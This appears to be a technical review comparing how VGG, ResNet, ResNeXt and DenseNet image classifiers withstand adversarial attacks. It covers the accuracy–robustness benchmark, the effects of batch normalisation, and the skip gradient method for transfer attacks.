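On ImageNet, DenseNet-121 had a top-1 error of 25.02% with a single crop per image. The 169-, 201- and 264-layer versions had errors of 23.80%, 22.58% and 22.15%. Huang and colleagues used public code for training ResNets and changed only the network. DenseNet-201, with 20 million parameters, had about the same error as ResNet-101, with more than 40 million. The test is fairly clean, and if anything it favours ResNet, since the settings had been chosen for ResNet. The proportional reduction in parameters was larger on CIFAR-10, where a 100-layer DenseNet with 0.8 million parameters reached 4.51% error and the 1,001-layer ResNet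 with 10.2 million reached 4.62%.

In a trained 40-layer DenseNet, Huang and colleagues found that layers spread their weights over many earlier outputs in the same block, which suggests that later layers do use the earlier channels. In the second and third blocks, the smallest weights fell on the channels arriving from the transition layer. They took this as a sign that many of those channels were redundant, which fits the good results from compression. Average weight is only a rough measure of use, though, because a large weight on a channel that hardly varies has little effect.

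The contrast between adding and concatenating is less absolute than it looks. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *ResNet or DenseNet?*, wrote both designs in a single form. Let X₀, X₁, … be the outputs of the earlier blocks and W the weights of the next convolution. Convolution is linear, so

ResNet: W(X₀ + X₁ + X₂) = WX₀ + WX₁ + WX₂

DenseNet: W[X₀, X₁, X₂] = W₀X₀ + W₁X₁ + W₂X₂.

ResNet and DenseNet both combine all the earlier outputs, but ResNet applies the same weights to each of them, while DenseNet has a separate set for each. This description simplifies a little because it leaves out the ReLUs, and a ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues still supports it. They gave a narrow ResNet-50 extra skip connections from every earlier block, without weights. This did not help, as error on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, went from 26.13%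 to 26.33%. Error fell to 24.12% when they normalised the signals on those connections and let the network learn a weight for each channel, which allowed it to treat earlier outputs differently.

Although DenseNet has few parameters, Zhang and colleagues note that its concatenation needs a lot of graphics memory, and that its many small convolutions run more slowly than a few large ones with the same amount of arithmetic. A memory-saving version takes about 20% longer to train.

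With a constant growth rate, DenseNet also has relatively few parameters in its late, low-resolution layers, where VGG and ResNet are widest. *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020) tests a DenseNet whose growth rate doubles from one block to the next. This version used parameters less efficiently than the standard DenseNet, but its error was much more competitive for a given amount of computation.

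### What changes from one family to another

Replacing VGG-16 with ResNet-50 does more than add skip connections. ResNet-50 also has batch normalisation, a larger first filter and three times the depth, and it averages over each channel where VGG-16 has two huge fully connected layers. Any of these differences could explain why an attack succeeds more often on one network than on the other. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 make a far better comparison because they share the same overall layout, depth and approximate size and differ only inside the block. The plain and residual 34-layer networks are even more alike, but researchers seldom attack plain networks of that kind because they have little other use.

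DenseNet-121 is only partly comparable with ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50. Huang et al. and Xie et al. both worked from the same public ResNet code and tested on a single crop of each image, so their error rates are roughly comparable: 23.9% for ResNet-50, 22.2% for ResNeXt-50 and 25.02% for DenseNet-121. But DenseNet-121 has a third as many parameters as either of the other two, so a difference in how it withstands attack could come from its size as easily as from its connections.

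The table gives the original ImageNet results, except that the ResNet parameter counts come from Zagoruyko and Komodakis and the DenseNet-121 count is calculated from the layer sizes.

| Family | How a block combines its signals | Parameters | Top-1 error | Competition result (top-5 error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Each layer receives only the previous layer's output | VGG-16: 138 million; VGG-19: 144 million | 24.8% for both (several image sizes) | Second in 2014 (7.3%) |
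| ResNet | x + f(x) | ResNet-50: 25.6 million; ResNet-152: 60.2 million | 22.85%; 21.43% (ten crops) | First in 2015 (3.57%) |
| ResNeXt | x + T₁(x) + … + T_C(x), usually with C = 32 | ResNeXt-50: 25.0 million; ResNeXt-101: about 44 million | 22.2%; 21.2% (one crop) | Second in 2016 (3.03%) |
| DenseNet | [x₀, x₁, …], with k new channels per layer | DenseNet-121: 8.0 million; DenseNet-201: 20 million | 25.02%; 22.58% (one crop) | None reported |

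## Eighteen ImageNet classifiers under the same attacks

In 2018 Su and colleagues ran the same attacks on 18 networks with standard training and measured how much an image had to change before each network misclassified it. They concluded that more accurate networks are easier to fool and that a network's architecture affects its robustness more than its size does, but both conclusions have held up only in part.

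### The networks and the measurements

The networks come from seven families, and ResNeXt is not one of them. MobileNets are small networks for phones, and NASNet uses building blocks found by an automatic search. The ResNets are the pre-activation version.

| Family | Networks | Parameters | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 60 million | 56.9% |
| VGG | 2 | 138–144 million | 71.1–71.5% |
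| Inception | 5 | 6.7–56.1 million | 69.8–80.4% |
| ResNet | 3 | 25.7–60.6 million | 75.6–77.8% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 8.2–29.0 million | 74.9–77.6% |
| MobileNet | 3 | 0.5–4.3 million | 41.5–70.9% |
| NASNet | 1 | 88.9 million | 82.7% |

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set and attacked each network on those it classified correctly. Some attacks aimed for any wrong label, some for a random one, and some for the label the network considered least likely. The four attack methods were FGSM, iterative FGSM (I-FGSM), C&W and EAD-L1. I-FGSM is a form of PGD that divides the budget equally among its steps. EAD-L1 is a version of C&W with an extra penalty on the total size of the pixel changes, which favours changing fewer pixels.

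Success rates were of little use for ranking the networks, because the iterative attacks succeeded almost every time on almost every network. Requiring a more confident wrong answer lowered the success rates but made them misleading. When C&W had to raise the target's logit at least 40 above every other logit, it almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, which other measures placed among the easiest networks to fool. Logits cover a wider range in some networks than in others, so a margin of 40 is harder to reach on some networks.

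The benchmark therefore compares the smallest successful change to each image, found by binary search. It also uses CLEVER, a score that requires no attack. CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the size of any successful change from how steeply the network's outputs can vary near an image. The estimate is statistical, so unlike certified accuracy it doesn't guarantee that changes below the bound will fail. Su and colleagues computed it for only 100 images because it is slow.

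### The accuracy line

For I-FGSM with random targets, Su and colleagues fitted this relation between a network's accuracy and the smallest successful L∞ change:

change = [2.9 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻².

VGG-16 has an accuracy of 0.715, so its error is 0.285, and the natural logarithm of that error is −1.255. The formula gives (−3.64 + 6.2) × 10⁻², or 0.0256. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 6.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

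| Network | Accuracy | Smallest change, from the formula | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 0.0376 | 9.6 |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 0.0256 | 6.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.8% | 0.0184 | 4.7 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 0.0111 | 2.8 |

Halving a network's error always lowers the result by 2.9 × ln 2 × 10⁻², or about 0.02. ResNet-152's result is 0.0184, so halving its error would make the result negative.

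The line was fitted to only six of the 18 networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These six form a Pareto frontier, which means that no other network in the set beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness. A line fitted to a frontier has to slope downwards, because if one frontier network is more accurate than another, it must also be less robust, or the other would not be on the frontier. There would have been no line to fit if a single network had been best on both measures. The slope gives little information about the 12 networks off the frontier. MobileNet-0.50-160 has an accuracy of 59.1%, for which the formula gives 0.036, but it was one of the most vulnerable of the 18.

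The trend among the frontier networks seems to be real. AlexNet classifies fewer images correctly than NASNet, so it may have faced an easier set of images, but Su and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the I-FGSM and C&W tests on the 327 images that all 18 networks got right. They also found it with least-likely targets, and CLEVER scores along the frontier fell in the same way.

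### Architecture or size?

Su and colleagues found that networks in the same family needed image changes of similar size to fool them, whatever their depth and number of parameters. AlexNet and ResNet-152 belong to different families and both have about 60 million parameters, but by the formula, the smallest change that fools AlexNet is twice as large as the one that fools ResNet-152.

Most of these families vary too little in size to show much about how size affects robustness. VGG-19 has only 4% more parameters than VGG-16. The largest ResNet has 2.4 times as many as the smallest, and the largest DenseNet has 3.5 times as many as the smallest. Across all eighteen models, the ratio is nearly 300. Only the Inception and MobileNet families vary much, with the largest model in each having more than eight times as many parameters as the smallest. Accuracy is also similar within the ResNet, DenseNet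 and VGG families, so similar robustness within one of them could reflect accuracy as well as architecture.

Deeper ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks were generally more accurate than shallower ones in the same family, and they also took slightly larger L∞ changes to fool. Higher accuracy therefore can't be enough on its own to make a network easier to fool, even though robustness fell as accuracy rose along the frontier.

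Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test in *RobustART* by training 49 architectures on ImageNet with matched settings, apart from a different optimiser for transformers and a few related designs. Two of their networks, the wide ResNet WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, a later design in the style of VGG, have almost the same number of parameters and the same clean accuracy. Under PGD with a budget of 0.5/255, 36.6% of attacks failed on the wide ResNet and 23.7% on RepVGG-B3. Architecture can evidently affect robustness even when size does not differ. In most families, though, larger networks were both more accurate and more robust. The evidence doesn't support a general rule about whether architecture or size matters more.

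The 18 networks also differ in ways mostly unrelated to how their blocks connect. Their reported accuracies come from three model collections, which may have used different training and preprocessing. Input sizes vary even among the three MobileNets, which take images 128, 160 and 224 pixels wide. A larger image gives an attacker more pixel values to alter, and Tang and colleagues found lower adversarial robustness at larger input sizes when they held other design choices fixed.

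Batch normalisation is a particularly awkward difference because it divides the networks on the frontier into two groups. The most robust, AlexNet and the two VGGs, predate it, while ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet all use it.

### VGG with and without batch normalisation

For a value h in a channel whose mean and variance over the current batch are μ and σ², batch normalisation computes

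h̃ = γ × (h − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β.

The small constant c prevents division by zero, and training adjusts γ and β. In a channel with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 7 becomes 1 before γ and β are applied. After training, the network normally uses stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics.

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) tested batch normalisation on VGG because VGG was developed without it, so they could add it without changing the rest of the architecture. This is harder with ResNet, whose design depended on batch normalisation from the start.

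They trained small VGGs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and downloaded pretrained VGGs for ImageNet. They attacked all of these networks with 20-step PGD under an L∞ limit. The limits were small, equivalent to about 4/255 of the pixel range for SVHN, 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.6/255 for ImageNet, which is why networks with standard training kept any accuracy.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy, without → with | Accuracy under PGD, without → with |
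|---|---|---|
| VGG-8, SVHN | 92.6% → 94.5% | 27.1% → 10% |
| VGG-8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% → 93.0% | 40.3% → 28.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet (top-5) | 90.4% → 91.5% | 32.8% → 22.0% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet (top-5) | 90.9% → 91.8% | 34.2% → 24.5% |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by one or two points but lowered accuracy under attack by roughly 10 to 17 points. The VGG-8 rows give the best-controlled comparison. For VGG-13, Galloway and colleagues used a higher learning rate with batch normalisation than without it, and the ImageNet networks came without training details. On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy under attack fell much less, by 2.4 to 4.2 points.

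A network can look weak under attack simply because its gradients are easier to follow. Galloway and colleagues checked for this by making adversarial examples on one network and using them to attack another. Examples made on a normalised VGG-11 left the plain VGG-11 with 58.8% top-1 accuracy, while examples made on the plain network left the normalised one with 42.4%. They took this as confirmation that the normalised network is weaker, but the comparison changes the source of the examples as well as the target. With a plain VGG-11 as the source, accuracy fell to 37.8% for the plain VGG-13 and 42.9% for the normalised VGG-13. With a normalised source, it fell to 58.2% for the plain network and 45.0% for the normalised one. Networks seem to be more exposed to sources that share their normalisation, so this check does not settle whether the normalised network is weaker, and the white-box results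 are better evidence.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) later reproduced the main effect in VGG and ResNet on ImageNet, in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. With an L2 budget of 0.25, adding batch normalisation lowered accuracy under PGD from 15.6% to 6.0% for VGG-16 and from 28.0% to 19.5% for ResNet-50. Three related operations, which take their averages over other sets of values, also reduced robust accuracy in every network tested. One of them, instance normalisation, cut a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 30.4% to 14.3% and also lowered its clean accuracy, from 66.5% to 63.1%.

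Galloway and colleagues argue that normalisation has this effect because it discards information about the size and spread of a layer's values, which helps to keep classes apart. Benz and colleagues think it helps a network to learn non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. In one test, they trained a ResNet-18 on images whose labels only non-robust features could predict. Without batch normalisation, the network never exceeded the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, but with it, the network began to learn after about 25 passes through the data. This result supports their account quite directly, although it doesn't show how normalisation makes such features easier to learn.

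Benz and colleagues also measured how much a small change to an image alters a network's gradient, since stable gradients tend to accompany robustness. Normalisation had a large effect on this measure, while depth, width and skip connections had only small effects by the end of training.

However, batch normalisation can't explain all the differences between families. In the ImageNet tests by Galloway and colleagues, DenseNet-121, which uses it, kept 34.8% top-5 accuracy under PGD, slightly more than the plain VGG-16. The order of VGG and ResNet also changes between tests. A normal ResNet-50 beat a plain VGG-16 by 19.5% to 15.6% in the L2 test above, but lost to it by 0.5% to 1.8% under an L∞ budget of 1/255.

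The effect is also specific to standard training. Benz and colleagues saw no influence on robust accuracy when they trained only on adversarial images. *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that adversarially fine-tuning only the batch-normalisation layers gives a CIFAR-10 network some robustness but lowers its clean accuracy.

### Does the accuracy line hold?

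An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, attacked eight ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and three ResNets, on 10,000 images that all eight classified correctly. Fooling the more accurate networks generally required larger changes to the image. For one tiger shark image, an attack had to change some pixel value by 9 steps to fool ResNet-152 but by only 1 to fool VGG-16.

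Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. Rozsa and colleagues used methods that need little computation because they compute one direction and follow it until the label changes. If the gradient soon changes direction, that path is much longer than the shortest one, and the network looks robust because the attack is weak. I-FGSM recomputes its direction at each step, so the 2018 benchmark gives the better estimate of the smallest change that alters the label.

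Even so, its formula fails beyond the range of the original data. The predicted change reaches zero at an accuracy of 88.2%, where ln(1 − accuracy) = −6.2/2.9. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 91.0% as the best accuracy of a standard ImageNet model, which the network CoCa reached in 2022. For CoCa the formula predicts a change of size −0.008, which is impossible because a size cannot be negative.

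Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, suggest a better way to compare architectures. Let α be a network's average loss on clean images and β its average loss under attack. For a chosen architecture, they look for the weights that minimise

ξβ + (1 − ξ)α

and repeat this for values of ξ between 0 and 1. Near 0 the result is close to standard training, and near 1 it is close to adversarial training. Each architecture thus traces a curve of possible compromises. The 2018 benchmark has one point for each network, near the accurate end of its curve, and two architectures that look equal there could differ a good deal further along.

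Later work supports a narrower claim, that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. Bunzel compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models with standard models of the same architecture and found that the adversarially trained models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. This trade-off comes from how a given architecture is trained, so it doesn't imply that a more accurate architecture is easier to fool. The larger and more robust networks in *RobustART* are evidence that it need not be. The line is best read as a description of six networks from 2012 to 2017.

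### Which examples transfer

Su and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made on one network fooled another, covering all 306 source-victim pairs among the 18 networks. Examples from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best under every attack. Examples from most other networks worked mainly on networks in the same family. With I-FGSM, nearly all untargeted examples transferred between ResNets of different depths, among the DenseNets, and between the VGGs. VGG-16's examples often fooled Inception-v2, but transfer in the other direction was rare.

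Su and colleagues point out that an attacker could use these patterns to identify a hidden network's architecture. If examples built for DenseNets fool the network and examples built for other architectures do not, it is probably a DenseNet.

The main I-FGSM comparison allowed large changes to the images, with a budget of 0.3, or about 77 steps out of 255. This is 19 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Transfer was weaker at budgets of 0.2 and 0.1, though the VGGs were still the best sources. The networks' different input sizes may also have affected the results for some pairs. Su and colleagues cropped images that were too large for the victim and added a white border to those that were too small, because resizing tends to destroy the adversarial pattern, but cropping or adding a border can itself change a network's prediction.

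How well VGG's adversarial examples transfer depends on which VGG the attacker uses. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested VGGs with batch normalisation at a budget of 15/255 and found them the weakest sources against other families. Examples from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 58.7% of the time, while VGG-13's examples fooled DenseNet-121 15.9% of the time. Transfer within the family was still strong, with VGG-13's examples fooling VGG-16 90.7% of the time. Because transfer differed by direction, Wu and colleagues concluded that similarity between two networks, which is the same in both directions, can't fully explain it.

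Benz and colleagues compared sources with and without batch normalisation directly. Averaging their I-FGSM results over three victims from other families (DenseNet-121, MobileNet-V2 and Inception-v3) gives these success rates:

| Source | With batch normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 42.8% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 86.9% |

Removing batch normalisation helped both sources, but ResNet-50 was the better source with or without it. Rozsa and colleagues had also found that ResNets generally made the best sources, perhaps because the single-direction attacks they used made larger changes to fool a ResNet. Su and colleagues had guessed that VGG's examples transfer well because later designs derive from its simple stack of convolutions. On this evidence, the lack of batch normalisation explains part of VGG's advantage, and VGG is not the best source in general. The attack method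 also matters, as the skip gradient method shows for networks with skip connections, and so does training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained sources keep a stable advantage across architectures.

The finding that adversarial examples transfer best within a family has held up better. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured transfer in both directions between 69 ImageNet networks, using PGD with a budget of 8/255. All had accuracies between 79% and 83%, which keeps accuracy from distorting the comparison. When they grouped the networks by how well examples transferred, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Wide ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 landed in the same group. This suggests that ResNeXt, which is missing from the 2018 benchmark, behaves much like a ResNet for transfer. The 69 networks include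 no VGG or DenseNet.

Hwang and colleagues also compared copies of ResNet-50 with one another. The percentages here are converted from their logarithmic score. Roughly 69% of adversarial examples transferred between copies that differed only in their random starting weights, and about 26% between copies trained differently, for example with other kinds of data augmentation or supervision. The average between different architectures was about 15%. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer almost as poorly between two networks with the same architecture as between two with different architectures, if the networks' training differs enough.

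## Skip connections and attacks that transfer

ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet use skip connections, but VGG does not. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker can use the skip connections of a source model to make adversarial examples that fool other networks far more often. They called this a security weakness of skip connections. There is good evidence that the attack works well, but much less that skip connections make a network easier to fool.

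### The gradient as a sum of paths

Take three residual blocks in a row. The input to the first is z₀, and the blocks' outputs are z₁, z₂ and z₃, where for example z₁ = z₀ + f₁(z₀). If z₀ changes slightly, z₁ changes by the same amount plus whatever change the layers in f₁ produce. The derivative of the block is therefore 1 + f₁′. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive blocks, so the gradient of the loss L at the first block's input is

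∂L/∂z₀ = ∂L/∂z₃ × (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′).

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms:

1 + (f₁′ + f₂′ + f₃′) + (f₂′f₁′ + f₃′f₁′ + f₃′f₂′) + f₃′f₂′f₁′.

Each term is one path from the loss back to the input. At every block, a path follows either the skip connection, which contributes a factor of 1, or the layers, which contribute f′. In a real network, each f′ is a matrix and the 1 is an identity matrix, so paths can cancel as well as add up. The formula also leaves out the ReLU after each addition in the original ResNet, and this ReLU blocks part of the gradient.

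*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced the idea of treating a ResNet as a collection of paths. Every extra block doubles the number of paths, so a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion. More than 95% of them go through 19 to 35 blocks and skip the rest. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along sampled paths and found that it shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. After accounting for the number of paths of each length, they found that most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

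VGG has only one path from input to output. Deleting any layer from a trained 15-layer VGG reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance, while deleting a single block from a ResNet usually made no noticeable difference.

### The skip gradient method

PGD normally uses the gradient as the network produces it. The skip gradient method multiplies every f′ by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

∂L/∂z₃ × (1 + γf₃′)(1 + γf₂′)(1 + γf₁′).

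A gradient path through the layers of k blocks is thus multiplied by γᵏ, while the path that uses only skip connections is not reduced. The method works by changing the relative weight of these paths. Shrinking the whole gradient equally would have no effect, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel. The method doesn't change the source model's predictions and needs no extra computation.

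Suppose every f′ is 0.8. The eight terms then add up to 1.8³ = 5.832, and the pure skip path contributes 1 of that, or 17%. With γ = 0.5, each f′ becomes 0.4, the total falls to 1.4³ = 2.744, and the pure skip path's share rises to 36%.

| Blocks whose layers the path uses | Number of paths | Share of gradient, γ = 1 | Share of gradient, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17.1% | 36.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 41.2% | 43.7% |
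| 2 | 3 | 32.9% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 8.8% | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues got the idea from a small experiment with ResNet-18 as the source. When they let the gradient pass only through the skip connections in the last two blocks, the attack's success rate against VGG-19 rose from 52.5% to 62.1%. They think skip connections preserve low-level information about the image that different networks share. An attacker can't remove the other paths altogether, though, because the gradient would then carry too little information about what the network recognises.

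The method also works on DenseNets. Concatenation passes a dense layer's input on unchanged, so the gradient again has a direct part and a part that goes through the layer. The attacker multiplies the second part by γ.

### Eight sources against Inception-v3

In their main test, Wu and colleagues used five ResNets and three DenseNets as sources and Inception-v3 as the victim. They drew 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all eight sources classified correctly and ran ten steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 16/255. They then repeated the attack with γ = 0.5. The success rates are averages over five runs.

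| Source | Residual blocks or dense layers | PGD | With the skip gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 58 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 82 | 30.9% | 60.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 98 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

The method helped with every source and added more than 13 percentage points for all but ResNet-18. The test used images that the sources classified correctly, so Inception-v3 may have misclassified some of them even without an attack. That would raise both columns equally without changing the gains.

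An attacker can also combine the skip gradient method with other ways of improving transfer. Two common ones are momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, and diverse inputs, which randomly resizes the image before computing each gradient. With DenseNet-201 as the source, these two together fooled Inception-v3 76.7% of the time, and adding the skip gradient method raised this to 85.7%.

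### Are skip connections a weakness?

The table above shows which source networks are useful to an attacker. The attacker can download any of them, regardless of which network the victim's owner has installed, so replacing a ResNet with a VGG would not stop the attacker from using a ResNet as the source. The experiment would have to compare victim networks to show that skip connections weaken the networks that have them.

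Wu and colleagues did attack several victim models, and their results show no such pattern. These are the attack success rates with DenseNet-201 as the source. SENet-154 is a later design based on ResNeXt, and Inception-ResNet-v2 adds skip connections to Inception-style blocks.

| Victim | Skip connections | PGD | With the skip gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | No | 57.6% | 82.7% |
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 59.8% | 86.7% |
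| SENet-154 | Yes | 39.8% | 72.0% |
| Inception-v3 | No | 36.0% | 65.5% |
| Inception-v4 | No | 31.8% | 58.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Yes | 25.9% | 55.0% |

The hardest and easiest victims to fool both have skip connections. The victims also differ in many other ways, so the table can't show whether skip connections make a network easier to fool. The white-box PGD results don't help answer this, since the attack succeeded on more than 99% of images for both ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201. White-box FGSM succeeded less often on ResNet-152 than on ResNet-18, but that may only mean that a single step is less reliable on a deeper network.

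Even for sources, the number of skip connections explains less than it seems to. Wu and colleagues concluded that examples transfer better from sources with more skip connections, but those networks also have more layers. In the first table, plain PGD did about equally well from ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, although ResNet-101 has four times as many blocks. With the skip gradient method, ResNet-34 was a better source than ResNet-50 by almost seven points, although both have 16 blocks. It also beat ResNet-101, which has twice as many. ResNet-34 uses basic blocks, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 use bottlenecks, so the type of block seems to matter as well.

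Much of DenseNet's lead comes from giving every source the same γ. Wu and colleagues found that 0.5 works well for DenseNets, but ResNets do better with about 0.2. Using 0.2 instead of the shared value raised ResNet-152's success rate against Inception-v3 from 44.8% to 57.2%. The method's gain over plain PGD was then 30.7 points for ResNet-152 and 29.5 for DenseNet-201, which by their count has about 30 times as many skip connections. DenseNet-201 was still the better source, by roughly the same margin as with plain PGD.

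The effect of a deeper source also depends on the victim. Against VGG-19, the older attacks became much less successful as the source went from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, while deeper sources tended to do better against SENet-154 and Inception-v3. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), which tested five sources, including ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121, on 11 victims, also reports that attacks from deeper or more complex sources did not always transfer better.

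VGG is the clearest evidence that attacks can transfer well without skip connections. It has none, yet attacks made on it transferred best in the 2018 comparison of 18 classifiers. A better test of the connections' effect would be to remove them from a network and leave the rest unchanged, as some experiments with adversarial training have done.

### Sources without skip connections

Several of the same researchers later extended the method to any network with paths of different lengths, even one without skip connections, in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024).

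Wang, Mo and colleagues used Inception-v3 as one of their source models. A typical block has four parallel routes: one with a single convolution, one with pooling and a convolution, one with two convolutions, and one with three. They multiplied the gradient by γ at every convolution, so the routes received factors of γ, γ, γ² and γ³, respectively. This gave the shorter routes more influence, as in a ResNet.

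They also adapted the method to vision transformers. A transformer block has two skip connections, one around the attention layer, which mixes information between patches, and one around a small stack of fully connected layers. Each connection has its own (1 + γf′) term, so the rest of the method stays the same.

These are the success rates of ten-step PGD without and with the method, using γ = 0.6 and a budget of 16/255. ViT-B is a standard vision transformer, and ConViT-B is a transformer with some properties of a convolutional network.

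| Victim | Source: ResNet-50 | Source: ViT-B | Source: Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.0% → 58.7% | 16.3% → 21.0% | 29.7% → 45.4% |
| DenseNet-201 | 43.2% → 65.0% | 10.0% → 13.3% | 14.1% → 21.4% |
| Inception-v4 | 13.7% → 27.0% | 7.6% → 9.1% | 29.6% → 44.9% |
| ConViT-B | 2.8% → 7.9% | 17.1% → 22.7% | 2.1% → 3.6% |

Inception-v3 has no skip connections and gained more than ViT-B against three of the four victims. Part of the difference may come from γ, because 0.6 is about the best value for Inception-v3, while networks with skip connections generally do better with smaller values. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the method works because of skip connections specifically. The method seems to depend on short paths, and skip connections are one way to provide them.

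It is less clear why short paths should transfer better. Wang, Mo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, some value of γ below 1 makes the attack point more directly away from the training data, but the proof covers only a network with two inputs and one residual block. They also mapped which parts of an image DenseNet-121 responded to. As γ fell, the pattern spread from small details to larger areas, and ResNet-50's confidence in the right answer dropped for the four images they examined. This fits the explanation, but four images are too few to establish it.

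### Transfer or plain damage?

A budget of 16/255 is four times the usual ImageNet limit for white-box attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that untargeted success at this budget may partly reflect general damage to the image. A heavily disturbed image can confuse many networks that share no particular weakness. The paper recommends a budget of 4/255 or a targeted attack.

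This objection applies to the 2020 results, because the skip gradient method changed the images somewhat more than PGD did. Within the same budget, the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel value was 7.7 steps with the skip gradient method and 6.3 with PGD. However, the larger changes probably aren't the main reason for the gain. A momentum attack made a typical change of 12.6 steps, but the images it produced using ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 50.2% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the skip gradient method.

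Targeted attacks give stronger evidence, because general damage would rarely make a network choose one particular label out of 1,000. Wang, Mo and colleagues added the method to a targeted attack that raises the chosen label's logit over 300 steps, with ResNet-50 as the source. The success rate rose from 37.9% to 63.5% against VGG-16 and from 70.0% to 84.9% against DenseNet-201.

### Adversarially trained sources

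The method does little against models defended by adversarial training. In the 2024 tests, it raised PGD's success rate against three such defences by 0.5 to 2.2 points. Changing how the source model is trained can have a much larger effect.

*Defense That Attacks*, published in December 2025, compares standard and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. The researchers trained 36 architectures adversarially and took the standard versions from a public collection. They tested how well attacks transferred from four small networks, including DenseNet-121, to eight larger ones, using both versions of each. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255, using a momentum attack that averages gradients over progressively brighter copies of the image.

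Attacks generated on adversarially trained models reduced the average accuracy of adversarially trained victims to 13.2%, compared with 48.1% for attacks generated on standard models. The difference was much smaller for standard victims, whose average accuracy was 26.6% and 32.9%, respectively. Among the families covered here, DenseNet-121 shows the same contrast.

| Victim | Accuracy without attack | Under attack from standard DenseNet-121 | Under attack from adversarially trained DenseNet-121 |
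|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201, standard | 74.8% | 8.5% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 72.8% | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| DenseNet-201, adversarially trained | 64.1% | 46.6% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-152, adversarially trained | 61.1% | 47.8% | 8.0% |

The source has the same architecture in every row, and changing only its training cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-152 from 47.8% to 8.0%. The exception is the first row, where the standard source did slightly better against a standard network from its own family.

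*Defense That Attacks* attributes the effect to the features the networks learn. In its ostrich example, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied more on feather texture and background. An attack on the bird's overall shape should fool more networks than an attack on details that only one network uses.

The victim networks were adversarially trained with a budget of only 2/255, while the attack used 16/255, so the figures are weak evidence about networks with stronger training. But Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found that adversarial examples could transfer poorly between a standard and a robust network with the same architecture, and better between robust networks with different architectures.

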